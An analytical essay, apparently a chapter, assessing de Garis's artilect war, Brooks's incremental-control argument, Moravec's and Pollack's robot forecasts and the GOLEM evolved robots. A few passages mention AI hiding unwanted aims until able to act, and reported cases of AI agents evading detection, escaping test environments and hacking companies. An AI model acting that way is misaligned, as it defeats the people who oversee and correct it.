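De Garis estimated the brain's capacity at 10¹⁶ bits a second by multiplying three round numbers: about 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons, about 10,000 (10⁴) connections per neuron, and at most about 10 bits a second per connection.

For the artilect, he assumed that every atom stores one bit and can switch it in a femtosecond, a thousandth of a trillionth of a second. An apple-sized object contains about 10²⁴ atoms, so it could make 10³⁹ switches a second. He rounded this up to 10⁴⁰, or 10²⁴ times the brain's rate. An asteroid-sized artilect would reach 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. The 2001 essay had put the asteroid's rate at 10⁵⁵ switches a second. But it gave the asteroid 10³⁶ atoms, which would make only 10⁵¹ switches a second at 10¹⁵ each, so his figures disagree by a factor of 10,000.

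De Garis based the calculation on storing one bit on each atom, which he expected engineers to achieve by about 2020 because the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year or two. In 2026 a memory cell on a commercial chip still contains many thousands of atoms. De Garis knew that such dense circuits would explode from their own heat if they worked like ordinary ones, which give off heat whenever they erase information. He therefore relied on reversible computing, in which a circuit keeps enough information to run backwards and so, in principle, need not give off that heat.

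He paid less attention to how long signals take to travel. He calculated that a machine of human intelligence, thinking a million times faster than a person, could complete a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. An asteroid-sized artilect that spread the work over its whole brain would need only picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. But light travels just 0.3 millimetres in a picosecond and takes about a millisecond to cross an asteroid 300 kilometres wide, so the parts could not work together on a problem at anything like that speed. Still, even if he were wrong by a factor of a trillion, the asteroid would remain far ahead of the brain in raw switching.

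Getting from switching to intelligence is much harder. De Garis conceded in the essay that size and speed do not automatically produce intelligence and called them "prerequisites". In 2008 he noted that the best supercomputers already ran at close to 10¹⁶ bits a second but were far from intelligent by human standards. He expected neuroscientists with molecular tools to discover what was missing. He also argued that building intelligent machines must be possible because nature already builds intelligent beings out of molecules. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks an intelligent machine cannot exist, but it does not show that 10³⁶ times the capacity would bring 10³⁶ times the intelligence, or what such a number would mean.

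The ratio also doesn't show that artilects would rule. Warwick's imaginary genius in the Thames had far more brain power than anyone else and still lost. Artilects would also need a motive to be hostile, and the calculation doesn't include one. De Garis compared them to people who swat mosquitoes without a thought, but those people have a motive, since mosquitoes bite. He also suggested that artilects might find people too slow to be interesting and ignore them, and his numbers give no reason to think either outcome is more likely. The war between Cosmists and Terrans could still happen, since it requires only that enough people believe in the danger and are willing to kill to prevent it.

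### Where "gigadeath" comes from

De Garis coined the word "gigadeath" for a war that kills billions. He reached that figure by extending a graph of deaths in three past wars, which he put at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second.

De Garis gave no formula, but the graph implies one. If the toll rose at a steady rate from 1 million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, it doubled about every 21 years. At that rate it would indeed reach billions, roughly 9 billion by 2090, but three points are very little evidence for a trend. The graph also omits the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed 20 million people or more in the 1850s and 1860s. With that war included, the toll hardly rises between the mid-19th century and 1918.

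On the same curve, a major war in 2026 would kill about a billion people. No war since 1945 has killed anywhere near as many people as the Second World War. That does not refute de Garis, because he was predicting the size of a major war, and great powers have not fought one with modern weapons. But nuclear weapons may have made such wars rarer as well as deadlier, which a graph of deaths in past wars cannot show. The graph also gives no reason to expect a war over artilects. De Garis described gigadeath as the typical toll of any major war late in this century, whatever its cause.

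### The CAM-Brain project

De Garis asked readers to take him seriously partly because he built artificial brains for a living. His method dated from his doctoral work in Brussels, where he used networks of 16 simulated neurons. A string of 2,048 ones and zeros set the strengths of the connections in each network. His program generated about 100 random strings, built a network from each and used its output to move a pair of stick legs on a screen. It kept the strings that made the legs walk furthest, copied them with small random changes, swapped sections between them and repeated the process. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked fairly well.

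In 1992 an engineer told de Garis about chips that a string of bits can rewire as often as the user likes. He saw that he could run the whole process on such a chip at electronic speed. The next year, at the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, he began the CAM-Brain Project, which aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine", and his networks grew inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change state according to the states of their neighbours. In 1995 he hoped to reach a thousand neurons within a year or so and a million within five years. The notice for a 1997 seminar, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, said that his group had already made circuits with 10 million neurons and expected to meet its target on time.

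The American engineer Michael Korkin built the hardware. In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara described a machine that could evolve a module of about 1,000 neurons in about a second, then run up to 32,000 modules together. The design later grew to 64,000 modules. By 1999 the project had admitted that it would reach 75 million neurons at most, according to a passage that a reader posted on Slashdot's *CAM-Brain*. The plan was for the machine to control a robot kitten called Robokoneko. Bioprocess Online (1999) reported that sceptics thought such networks were too small, and that the developers could not predict exactly how the system would perform.

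The machine could handle 75 million neurons, a figure de Garis described in 2001 as "only one order of magnitude off", but nobody had yet assembled them into a brain. His team was still evolving modules one at a time, for tasks such as detecting whether a line was moving up or down, and some modules would not evolve. He called the work a "black art" with no theory to guide it. The manufacturer had stopped making the chips, and Korkin had to test the remaining ones himself, so the machines did not work properly until mid-2000.

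By then de Garis had left Japan for Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, with a $1 million grant from the city's government. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, and he published his last paper on CAM-Brain in 2002. In 2008 he started again in China with a four-year, 3 million yuan grant and a more modest plan for 15,000 modules. He retired in 2010.

The project is a good reason to distrust his timetables, since he missed his target in the field he knew best. It also illustrates the gap between capacity and intelligence, because the machine had room for 75 million neurons but no useful function for most of them. The project is much weaker evidence against his forecast of a war. De Garis pointed out that others might succeed where he failed, and his claim about how people would react to artilects does not depend on who builds them.

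### Prophecy and the BBC programme

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books on robotics and AI: a feeling of not belonging in the world, a longing for a new heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. His later book, also titled *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), traced the hope of copying minds into machines, as described by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, to the same traditions. He also counted *The Artilect War* as an apocalypse.

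Much of the book fits the comparison, including its descriptions of "puny" human lives and of immortal artilects that might create universes. The third feature fits less well, because only the Cyborgs would be transformed and most other people might die. De Garis would not have taken the comparison as an insult, since he described Cosmism as a scientist's religion and said the prospect of building gods filled him with religious awe.

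Geraci was interested in the influence of such books whether or not their predictions came true, and a forecast that resembles a prophecy can still be correct. *Engineering Prophecies* makes a more direct objection, that the leap from useful software to godlike machines is larger than its advocates admit. De Garis tried to fill that gap with neuroscience and molecular engineering, but he relied on discoveries that nobody had made. He asked the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, and Singer told him that he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

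The BBC science series *Horizon* set de Garis against the optimist Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for forecasts based on the growth of computing power, in an episode on 24 October 2006. *Introducing humans version 2.0* (Van der Pool, 2006), an article by the programme's producer, described both positions. Kurzweil expected computers to match the human mind by 2029. He thought people could then improve their brains with implants and copy their minds into machines, which would make them in effect immortal. De Garis feared that artilects would treat people like mosquitoes. He later recommended the programme to readers of his paper as a "clash of opinions".

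Both sides nevertheless thought the arrival of such machines was inevitable, according to the BBC's listing for *Human v2.0*. A hostile review, The Register's *BBC abandons science* (2006), complained that the programme confused the mind with the brain and the number of transistors on a chip with the power of a computer. It called de Garis a "sock puppet" who accepted Kurzweil's premise and merely disliked the result. That was unfair to de Garis, who had held his view for years, but it was a fair criticism of the debate, in which nobody questioned the premise. The review also claimed that software was getting worse so quickly that superhuman machines were getting further away, which now looks wrong.

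Kurzweil's hope is close to the Cyborg position, which de Garis had answered in 2001 by arguing that people would become Cyborgs at unequal rates. Kurzweil could be right that there would be nobody left to fight if implants reached nearly everyone at about the same time. But if the rich or the enthusiastic got them first, de Garis's worry that others would fear and hate the Cyborgs would be hard to dismiss, although hatred usually stops well short of extermination.

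### The two camps in 2025 and 2026

De Garis again predicted "a major war over the issue" between Terrans and Cosmists in an undated Vice interview, *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*. By 2025 companies were openly trying to build superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people at almost everything. An open letter that October called for a prohibition on developing it.

Two developments closely match the early part of the story de Garis told in 2001. Talking machines went from toys to something that worried people within a few years, and their builders cite competition, including between the United States and China, as a reason not to stop.

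The people involved are harder to fit into his camps. A Cosmist accepts the risk of human extinction for the sake of something greater. A few people talk this way, but most who promote AI promise benefits to human beings. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) draws on Geraci to describe a dream in which technology repairs the world and extends the life of the body, which is much closer to Kurzweil than to the Cosmists. Most opponents are not Terrans either. A Terran would never allow superintelligence, whereas the open letter asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. Hinton is not a Terran either, since he proposes making such machines care about people.

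Some of the loudest warnings come from people building the machines, as de Garis was. He expected many people to share his divided feelings, and he thought they would eventually have to choose a side. So far many have not, and they argue about safety tests, laws and the pace of development, where compromise is possible. He placed the war in the second half of the century, so his forecast cannot be judged for decades.

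## Rodney Brooks's argument that people would choose what robots become

Rodney Brooks thought that people would make a long series of small decisions about which robots they liked, and that these decisions would prevent an uprising. De Garis, by contrast, expected people to fight a war over whether to build machines more intelligent than themselves. Brooks set out his view in *Flesh and Machines: How Robots Will Change Us*, a popular book published in early 2002, and in interviews the same year.

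Brooks gave the shortest version of this argument in Salon's *Flesh, robots and God* (2002). The interviewer, John Glassie, had just watched *Westworld*, a film in which an amusement park's robot gunslinger becomes a real killer, and he asked how likely people were to create monsters. Brooks replied that nobody would build a super-intelligent robot from scratch. He said people would build robots one after another over the next 20 to 40 years and decide which traits to keep. When they found they disliked "uppity robots", they would "put controls in them". When Glassie asked about a fiendish genius working alone, Brooks compared the idea to somebody building a 747 in his backyard.

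Brooks also expected the line between people and robots to fade. He told MIT Technology Review that over about 30 years people would put more and more robotic technology into their bodies, while engineers would start building robots from biological materials. Eventually both would be made of the same materials. He called this "the crux of my argument".

His case against an uprising therefore has four premises. Robots improve in small steps. People notice unwanted traits at each step, and remove them or add controls. No lone inventor can leap ahead of everyone else. Finally, people will merge with their machines, so there will never be two distinct sides. The first two matter most, because a rebellious robot would have to come from a long line of robots that had each satisfied their owners.

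### Why Brooks thought machines could have minds

Brooks believed that machines could think and feel. He told Salon that people are themselves machines, made of biological molecules that interact according to rules. Since people have emotions, he saw no reason in principle why a machine of silicon and steel could not have them too. After Deep Blue beat him, Garry Kasparov had said that at least the computer didn't enjoy it. Brooks saw this sort of consolation as a response to another in a long line of blows to human pride, after the discoveries that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and that people are animals.

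Some robots in Brooks's laboratory already displayed emotions, and he expected people to eventually accept these emotions as real, as they had come to accept evolution. This was too hasty, because a programmer can make a robot look frightened without giving it any fear. The display alone is weak evidence that a robot feels anything.

When Glassie asked whether robots might want to survive and be able to reproduce, Brooks said nobody knew how to build such machines, but he didn't see why it shouldn't be possible. So he accepted that machines could in principle have the "will to survive" that Warwick expected to make them fight back. The two men disagreed about whether people would let it develop.

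Brooks also thought that questions about personhood for robots would start to come up within the century. He compared the reluctance to grant it with earlier refusals to treat Africans and Jews as persons, though he noted that robots differ in some ways. This possibility weakens his safeguard, because the owner of a robot that deserves rights may not be entitled to remove a trait just because it is annoying. If people keep adding controls anyway, the robot has a grievance, which is close to the plot of *R.U.R.*

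Brooks said that people may not be clever enough to build a robot human, just as nobody thinks a raccoon could build a robot raccoon, despite its clever paws. The comparison is a fair warning that such a limit could exist, but it does not show that people have reached theirs. People divide up work and routinely build things that no single person understands. They can also build things that nobody understands, as de Garis did when he bred neural networks by trial and error.

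### Kurzweil's review and "the juice"

In the book, Brooks suggested that scientists were still missing something about living things, which he called "the juice", but he admitted that he had no evidence for it. He thought it might be a principle that biologists had failed to recognise, and he did not mean a soul or anything else that a machine could never have. At the time he was running a research group on what separates living from non-living matter, down to the level of bacteria.

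Ray Kurzweil, one of the thinkers Brooks disputes in the book, replied in *Wired*. *Review of Flesh and Machines* (Kurzweil, 2002) praised Brooks's answers to people who deny that machines can think, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, who had attributed consciousness to quantum effects inside neurons. Kurzweil and Brooks also agreed that computers would match the brain's raw computing power within a couple of decades, but they disagreed about what else a machine would need.

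Brooks complained that Kurzweil had no recipe for the software. Kurzweil answered that scientists would get one by reverse engineering the brain, studying how its parts work and copying the principles. Brooks also objected that this plan neglected the body and the hormones and other chemicals that bathe the neurons. Kurzweil replied that the chemicals carry little information and are easier to model than neurons, and that Brooks, as a roboticist, should know that a machine can have a body.

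Kurzweil's reply about the body is good. His reply about the chemicals is harder to accept, because a signal can carry little information and still change how everything else behaves. In 2017, Brooks gave what amounts to a rejoinder. He wrote that biologists had known the complete wiring of one small worm, with its 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, for about 30 years. A project to simulate the worm from the bottom up was, by its own account, not yet halfway there, and a human brain is vastly larger.

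Brooks was right that copying a brain would be very slow. But he was wrong if he thought this would hold back capable machines, because engineers found another way to build them. In 2002 he told Salon that he was waiting for "two or three young Einsteins" to solve machine vision. Researchers largely solved it in the 2010s by training neural networks, without reverse engineering the brain or finding the juice.

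### Robots built in layers

Brooks's trust in small steps fits the way he built robots. A typical mobile robot of the 1970s sensed its surroundings, built a computer model of them, and planned a route before it moved. Soon after arriving in the United States, Brooks helped the roboticist Hans Moravec with a robot from this period. In Discover's 2010 panel discussion *The Rise of the Machines Is Not Going as We Expected*, Brooks recalled that in 1979 the robot took six hours to travel 20 metres across a crowded room.

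In the mid-1980s Brooks dropped the central model. His robots instead checked their surroundings repeatedly, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". Afifi-Sabet (2026) connects this line with today's robots in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks*. Each robot ran many simple behaviours at once, each linking sensors to motors fairly directly. Brooks arranged these behaviours in layers, so that a higher layer could override a lower one when its task was more important. He called this the subsumption architecture.

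Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing about a kilogram, is the best-known example. Its lowest layer made it stand up. Another layer swung the legs forward in turn to make it walk, and others helped it keep its balance and lift its feet over obstacles. The top layer used heat sensors to steer it towards warm bodies. Kurzweil's review describes a few dozen simple programs running in parallel that together produced "animal-like behavior". Genghis had no plan to chase people and no concept of a person, though it could look otherwise to someone watching it follow a visitor.

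With this method, an engineer adds one behaviour, watches the robot run, and removes the behaviour if the result is bad. If visitors had disliked a robot that followed them, Brooks could have disconnected the top layer, and the robot would still have walked. His argument about uppity robots applies the same procedure to society as a whole.

Other researchers were not persuaded at first. Brooks writes in *Peer Review* that two reviewers advised a journal to reject his 1986 paper on layered control, but the editor published it anyway. Another reviewer called a companion paper "an extended, wandering complaint". That paper contained his first mention of robot vacuum cleaners, and the layered method later led directly to the Roomba.

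### Would people notice a bad trait in time?

The Roomba is also the best evidence that Brooks's kind of selection works. He told Discover that the first version had a rocker switch, and customers kept ringing technical support because they couldn't tell which way was on. Later models had a single button marked "Clean". Soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq complained about the menus on iRobot's military robots, so the company sent controllers modelled on the hand-held Game Boy console. After five minutes the soldiers had mastered 85 per cent of what the robot could do.

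In both cases the users could see the problem, it did little damage, and the company could change the next model. SWORDS partly fits this pattern too, if its faults were found before certification, as the manufacturer said. The gun at Lohatla does not fit, because its manufacturer had not shared news of an earlier failure abroad, and a fault can be fixed only if someone able to fix it learns about it.

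Brooks extended this reasoning from mechanical faults and awkward switches to hostile machines in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), a long essay on forecasting errors. He argued that before anyone built an evil super-intelligence, there would be somewhat less intelligent, belligerent machines. Before those there would be "really grumpy machines", and before those merely annoying ones. By the time it mattered, people would have plenty of experience and would have changed both the machines and the world around them. He called the alternative a Hollywood scenario, in which one astonishing invention arrives in a world otherwise the same as today's.

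The sequence is plausible if bad temper grows along with intelligence and the machine shows it at every stage. But a machine could have an unwanted aim without being bad-tempered, and behave well until it was able to act. Brooks's filter would keep both the machines that lack an unwanted trait and those that hide it, because people would scrap only the machines that show it. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that AI agents had already acted in ways that appeared designed to evade detection, and gave the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face as an example.

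Brooks's later essays give another reason to doubt his argument. He argued in 2017 that people are poor judges of machines because they see a robot do one task and assume it has all the abilities of a person who could do that task. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, also from 2017, he wrote that the humanoids in public shows were "fake", meaning that a team of usually six people operated them from off stage. He offered these as reasons not to overestimate robots, but buyers who cannot tell what a machine can do will also find it hard to spot what is wrong with it.

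### Who does the choosing

Brooks said that "we" would decide, but did not say who "we" were. In 2002 armed forces did much of the choosing. Brooks told MIT Technology Review that the US Department of Defense was paying for 95 per cent of his laboratory's research when he became its director. He thought this was far too much, and had reduced it to about 65 per cent. After the September 11 attacks there was also a push to put robots that were "not quite ready" into service, and buyers in a hurry will accept traits they would otherwise reject.

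Still, armies have strong reasons to want obedient robots, because no general would order a weapon that might pick its own side. Military demand therefore favours robots that kill effectively and follow orders, which makes misuse more likely but, if anything, makes an uprising less likely. The danger of an uprising comes more from the rivalry that Warwick described, which could lead an army to accept a system it does not fully trust.

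By 2010 Brooks himself did not want to leave the matter to buyers. He told Discover that people were scared of giving robots "targeting authority", the power to decide whom to shoot. He did not expect the US military to do this soon, but thought that insurgents might, and he suggested that it could be time to amend the Geneva Conventions. Such an amendment would be unnecessary if people reliably rejected dangerous traits. He also thought that automatic systems might soon judge better than frightened 19-year-olds with guns, since a robot doesn't have to shoot first.

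Companies that sold home robots had a stronger incentive to make them safe. Lawyers had warned iRobot that customers would sue it constantly over the Roomba. The company built triple redundancy into various safety systems, and after five million sales it had not faced one safety lawsuit. Robin Murphy, a rescue-robot specialist on the same panel, saw the opposite attitude among people who built prototypes for the military. They wanted to make their "widget" work and gave little thought to the consequences, and when a machine misbehaved, they said the environment had been unpredictable. Brooks's premise holds fairly well when the customer is also the person the robot might hurt, but it is much weaker when they are different people.

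### Systems that nobody assembles piece by piece

An engineer could point to the layer that made Genghis follow people. Engineers usually can't do this with today's large neural networks, which developers train rather than wire by hand. Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, says in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* that people often describe training as less like well-understood construction and more like "steering the growth of an organism". Developers can train a network to behave differently, but they cannot simply remove one trait and leave the rest unchanged.

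Half of Brooks's premise still holds after this change. Companies still release models one after another, test them and respond to complaints, so people do choose among finished systems. But they have lost much of their ability to inspect and remove the parts, which makes them more like animal breeders than engineers. Brooks might have been comfortable with that, since he pointed out in 2017 that people had lived with horses and used them for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses". Horses have desires of their own and are far stronger than people, but they are not more intelligent, and Warwick and de Garis were worried about machines that would be.

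Brooks made the remark about horses while attacking researchers who hoped to prove mathematically that an AI system shared human goals, which he called a vain hope. He argued that large teams had tried for years and failed to prove that hackers could not break into a 1,000-line program, so nobody would prove much about a large AI system. He was probably right, but the same argument weakens his own position, because the controls he promised in 2002 would also be software that people would have to rely on without proof.

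It is unclear how small the steps will be. On the 2010 panel Brooks measured progress by how far a robot could travel in six hours without help. The figure was 20 metres in 1979, 2,000 metres in 1992 for a robot that gave tours of his laboratory, and 200 kilometres in a desert race in 2005. The distance doubled about 13 times in 26 years, slowly enough for anybody to watch. In 2017 he warned readers against this kind of curve. He wrote that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had been 30 years in the making, yet nobody "saw it coming". He expected that there might be more such jumps. This is hard to reconcile with his assurance to Salon that robots would not "jump up and surprise us", unless people always have time to react between an invention and its widespread use.

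### The backyard 747 and the merger

The comparison with the 747 has held up well as an argument against a lone genius building advanced AI. De Garis never finished his artificial brain, and the most capable AI systems now come from large companies with enormous computing centres. But Boeing does build 747s, so the comparison doesn't rule out a company or government going ahead while others object. It also stops applying once the first system exists, because a program, unlike an airliner, is easy to copy, and a stolen copy works as well as the original.

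Brooks's 30-year prediction that people would merge with machines runs until about 2032. His evidence in 2002 was the cochlear implant, which sends sound signals directly to the auditory nerve and which tens of thousands of people already had. He told his children that their own children would rebel by getting wireless Internet implants and messaging friends while seeming to listen to their parents. That behavior became common when he expected, but with phones instead of implants. Medical implants have spread because they restore abilities that patients have lost. Healthy people have shown little interest in surgery to gain extra abilities, as Warwick discovered after his own implants.

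Even if people merged with machines as fully as Brooks predicted, their implants would give them no more control over a robot in a warehouse or a program on somebody else's computer. Merging would prevent a conflict between people and machines only if few capable machines remained outside human bodies, and Brooks's own company was selling such machines by the million. De Garis's worry that people would merge at unequal rates applies here too. The prediction does change the picture of a war between a human army and a robot army, because many people in Brooks's future would have good reason to side with the robots.

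### From choice to distance

In November 2014 Brooks answered a series of public warnings about malevolent AI with an essay, reprinted by Robohub as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). His first advice was to relax. By then he was relying much less on the argument about human choice and much more on how far off malevolent AI was. He thought it a mistake to worry about it "anytime in the next few hundred years". With spectacular luck, he wrote, people might have AI with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

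His main example was again the Roomba, which he thought perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot in the world. It came out on schedule, found its way around furniture that had moved, avoided the stairs, and circled over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer detected grit in the airflow. But it did not know that houses or people existed, and it treated a person in its path like any other obstacle. Brooks argued that to be evil towards people, a machine would need intentions, an understanding of human goals, and dexterous hands or other tools, and that each of these would take very hard research.

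This is a strong reply to anyone who feared the robots of 2014, but it lists more than a dangerous machine needs. A machine can do great harm without malice, and a program that can break into other computers does not need hands. Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, which found no difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which should have made him more careful with his own figure of a few hundred years.

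The 2017 essay repeated the argument from distance, then considered whether a machine could cause harm without malice. A well-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which turns everything within reach into them. Brooks thought such a machine could never exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. But it is possible to understand that people object without caring, as swindlers do, and Brooks did not explain why a machine that understood would also care.

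Some of his examples from that year are out of date. He wrote that a system able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of determining whether a person can eat a Frisbee, and that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. By 2026 ordinary AI models could do both. He also predicted that people would use AI for malevolent purposes long before AI had any such purposes of its own, and that prediction still held in 2026.

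His forecasts about physical robots have done much better. In 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every year. He predicted that no robot able to help old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, would be in use before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks could find no solid demonstration of even one of these tasks. He still does not expect a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. "Many think we are already there; I say we are not at all there," he wrote at the start of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026). He does not expect a robot with any real idea of its own existence before 2050.

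In his latest essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published on 1 August 2026, Brooks (2026) argues that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Publicity can spread in months, and he notes that advertisements for AI agents went from nothing to covering San Francisco's buses in about a year. Widespread use typically takes 20 years or more, even for software, and a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape an economy. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that there was no reason to think this time was different.

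If he is right, people will have decades to notice what they dislike and change it, much as he said in 2002. But slow adoption protects people only from harm that comes with widespread use. In the incidents that Harvard Magazine mentions, AI agents broke out of their test environments and hacked other companies before any customer could choose or reject them.

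## Jordan Pollack's doubts about rapid progress in robots

Brooks expected people to steer robots as the robots improved. Jordan Pollack doubted that robots would improve nearly as fast as most people imagined, and he thought this undermined both the hopes and the fears about them. Hans Moravec, whose slow robot Brooks had helped with in 1979, made the most detailed forecast of rapid progress.

### Moravec's forecast

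In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec predicted that robots would match lizards by about 2010, mice by 2020, monkeys by 2030 and people by 2040. The lizard-like robots would follow fixed programs, the mouse-like ones would learn from reward and punishment, the monkey-like ones would rehearse their actions in a simulated world, and the human-like ones would reason. He worked out the dates by estimating how much computing power each stage needed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and when that much would be cheap.

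Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most of the nervous system. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second (1,000 MIPS). The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. Moravec rounded this up to 100,000, assumed that the rest of the brain does about as much work per gram, and arrived at 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

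The dates depend on how quickly computers improve. The mouse-like robot of 2020 would need about 100,000 MIPS, and the human-like robot of 2040 would need 1,000 times as much. A thousandfold increase in 20 years takes about ten doublings, so the computing power available at a given price would have to double every two years. Computers had been improving at about that rate for decades. People often call this trend Moore's law, although Gordon Moore was originally describing the number of components on a chip.

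Moravec also blamed a lack of computing power for robots having been so disappointing. Research robots had made do with about 1 MIPS for decades, then quickly went through 10 and 100 to 1,000 MIPS. If he was right, robots were about to get much better.

This reasonably explains why a robot in 1979 needed hours to cross a room. It is less convincing as a forecast because, as Brooks told Kurzweil, a fast enough computer still needs a program. Weight is also a poor guide to what a brain can do, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's.

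### The two visions that Pollack rejected

In "Ethics for the Robot Age", published in *Wired* in January 2005, Pollack described an optimistic and a pessimistic vision of the future of robots and wrote that "both visions are wrong". Optimists hope that robots will double in quality every 18 months and bring about a utopia like the one in *The Jetsons*, a 1960s cartoon about a family with a robot maid. Pessimists fear that humanoid robots will reproduce, become more intelligent and wipe out humanity.

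Honda's ASIMO robot went from 1.6 km/h in 2000 to 6 km/h in 2005. At the optimists' rate, it would have reached 16 km/h by 2005 and broken the sound barrier by 2015. Chips could keep doubling in performance because engineers kept shrinking their parts, and a smaller transistor does the same job with less energy, but a robot that has to lift an adult out of bed cannot shrink in the same way.

Some abilities did improve almost as fast as chips, such as unaided travel, which Brooks used to measure progress. But finding a route depends heavily on computing, so it should be among the skills that benefit most from faster chips. Washing someone or changing a bed also requires hands, touch and strength.

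Pollack wanted people to consider other questions. In *Ethical Questions For The Age Of Robots*, the Slashdot user balancedi listed several, including whether robots should eat or excrete, whether they should be like people, and whether people should be like robots. Some readers thought these were absurd, and one asked why they were ethical questions, since engineers decide what a robot runs on. But engineers also decided what cars would run on, and the exhaust affected everyone. Even a stupid robot that burns fuel uses up something people may need and leaves waste behind.

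Pollack had given a more concrete reason for his doubts in an Associated Press interview that appeared in HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000). He said a simple robot vacuum cleaner could cost millions to develop and then sell for $5,000, because engineers would have to stop it from hitting furniture and falling down stairs. A customer could instead hire somebody at minimum wage and give them a $100 vacuum cleaner. Intelligent humanoids cost so much to build, he said, that "we just can't get the economics going".

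Pollack was wrong about vacuum cleaners. Two years later iRobot started selling the Roomba, and kept its price to about $200 by making it very simple. He was much closer to right about humanoids, since Honda never sold ASIMO to the public. Cost also matters to the pessimists' predictions, because an army of robots is possible only if somebody can afford to build one.

### Breeding robots in a computer

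Pollack hoped to cut the cost by doing without human designers. He worked in evolutionary robotics, in which a computer designs robots through repeated variation and selection, much as de Garis bred the networks for CAM-Brain. Most researchers in the field either evolved creatures only in simulation or evolved only the controller for a robot that people had designed and built. Pollack and Hod Lipson, a researcher in his laboratory, wanted to evolve the whole robot and have a machine make it.

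Lipson and Pollack described the result of their program, GOLEM (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics), in *Nature* in August 2000. In the paper, *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, they argued that robots were rare because only mass production could cover the cost of designing them, and only toys, weapons and industrial systems such as cash machines justified mass production.

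GOLEM built its robots' bodies from bars with ball joints at their ends. Actuators, bars that a motor can lengthen or shorten, made the bodies move. Artificial neurons, simple units that send signals to one another, controlled the actuators. The robots had no sensors, so they could repeat a pattern of movements but not react to anything.

Lipson and Pollack started with 200 empty robots, which had no bars and no neurons. The program then repeated the same cycle:

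1. It picked a parent. A robot that had travelled twice as far as another was twice as likely to be picked.
2. It copied the parent and made at least one random change. There was a 10 per cent chance of a small change to the length of a bar or the strength of a neural connection. Splitting a bar or joint to add a new piece had a 3 per cent chance, as did connecting a neuron to a bar or disconnecting it. Adding or removing a loose part had a 1 per cent chance.
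3. It simulated the new robot for 12 cycles of its neural network and measured how far the robot's centre of mass had moved.
4. It put the new robot into the population in place of another, which it picked at random.

At first none of the robots moved, because movement requires at least a neural network with a changing output connected to an actuator, and this usually took several tens of generations to appear. The researchers let the process run for 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated trials. The resulting robots typically had around 20 parts. Some were symmetrical, although the process didn't require symmetry, perhaps because a symmetrical robot is more likely to move in a straight line.

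Another program turned the best designs into solid shapes, and a commercial 3D printer built them in layers of plastic, with each ball already inside its socket. People then snapped in standard motors and loaded the neural network onto a small computer. They had also programmed the simulation with the materials and parts the printer could produce.

By the time of the paper they had made three robots, each about 20 cm long. The table gives the distance each one covered in 12 cycles, with the real distance adjusted because the printed robots were smaller than the simulated ones.

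| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance in reality (cm) | Printing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 22 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 12 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 18 |

The tetrahedron matched its simulation almost exactly, but the other two robots covered less than 40 per cent of the expected distance. Lipson and Pollack explained that the two robots' limbs slipped, which the simulation had missed because its friction was unrealistic. As a result, the tetrahedron came last in the simulation but first on the table. Selection had probably favoured the other two partly for a grip they did not have in reality. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to improve robots at the speed of a computer, because the computer can improve only the simulated robot, and somebody still has to build and test the real one.

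Progress inside the simulation was also uneven. Traubman reported in the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that it came in jumps, and that the gaps between jumps grew longer as the robots developed (Traubman, in *The natural selection of robotics*). Progress of this kind slows down, unlike the steady doubling that Moore's law describes. The small set of parts and the single task may have caused the slowdown, and robots in a richer simulation might have kept making progress for longer.

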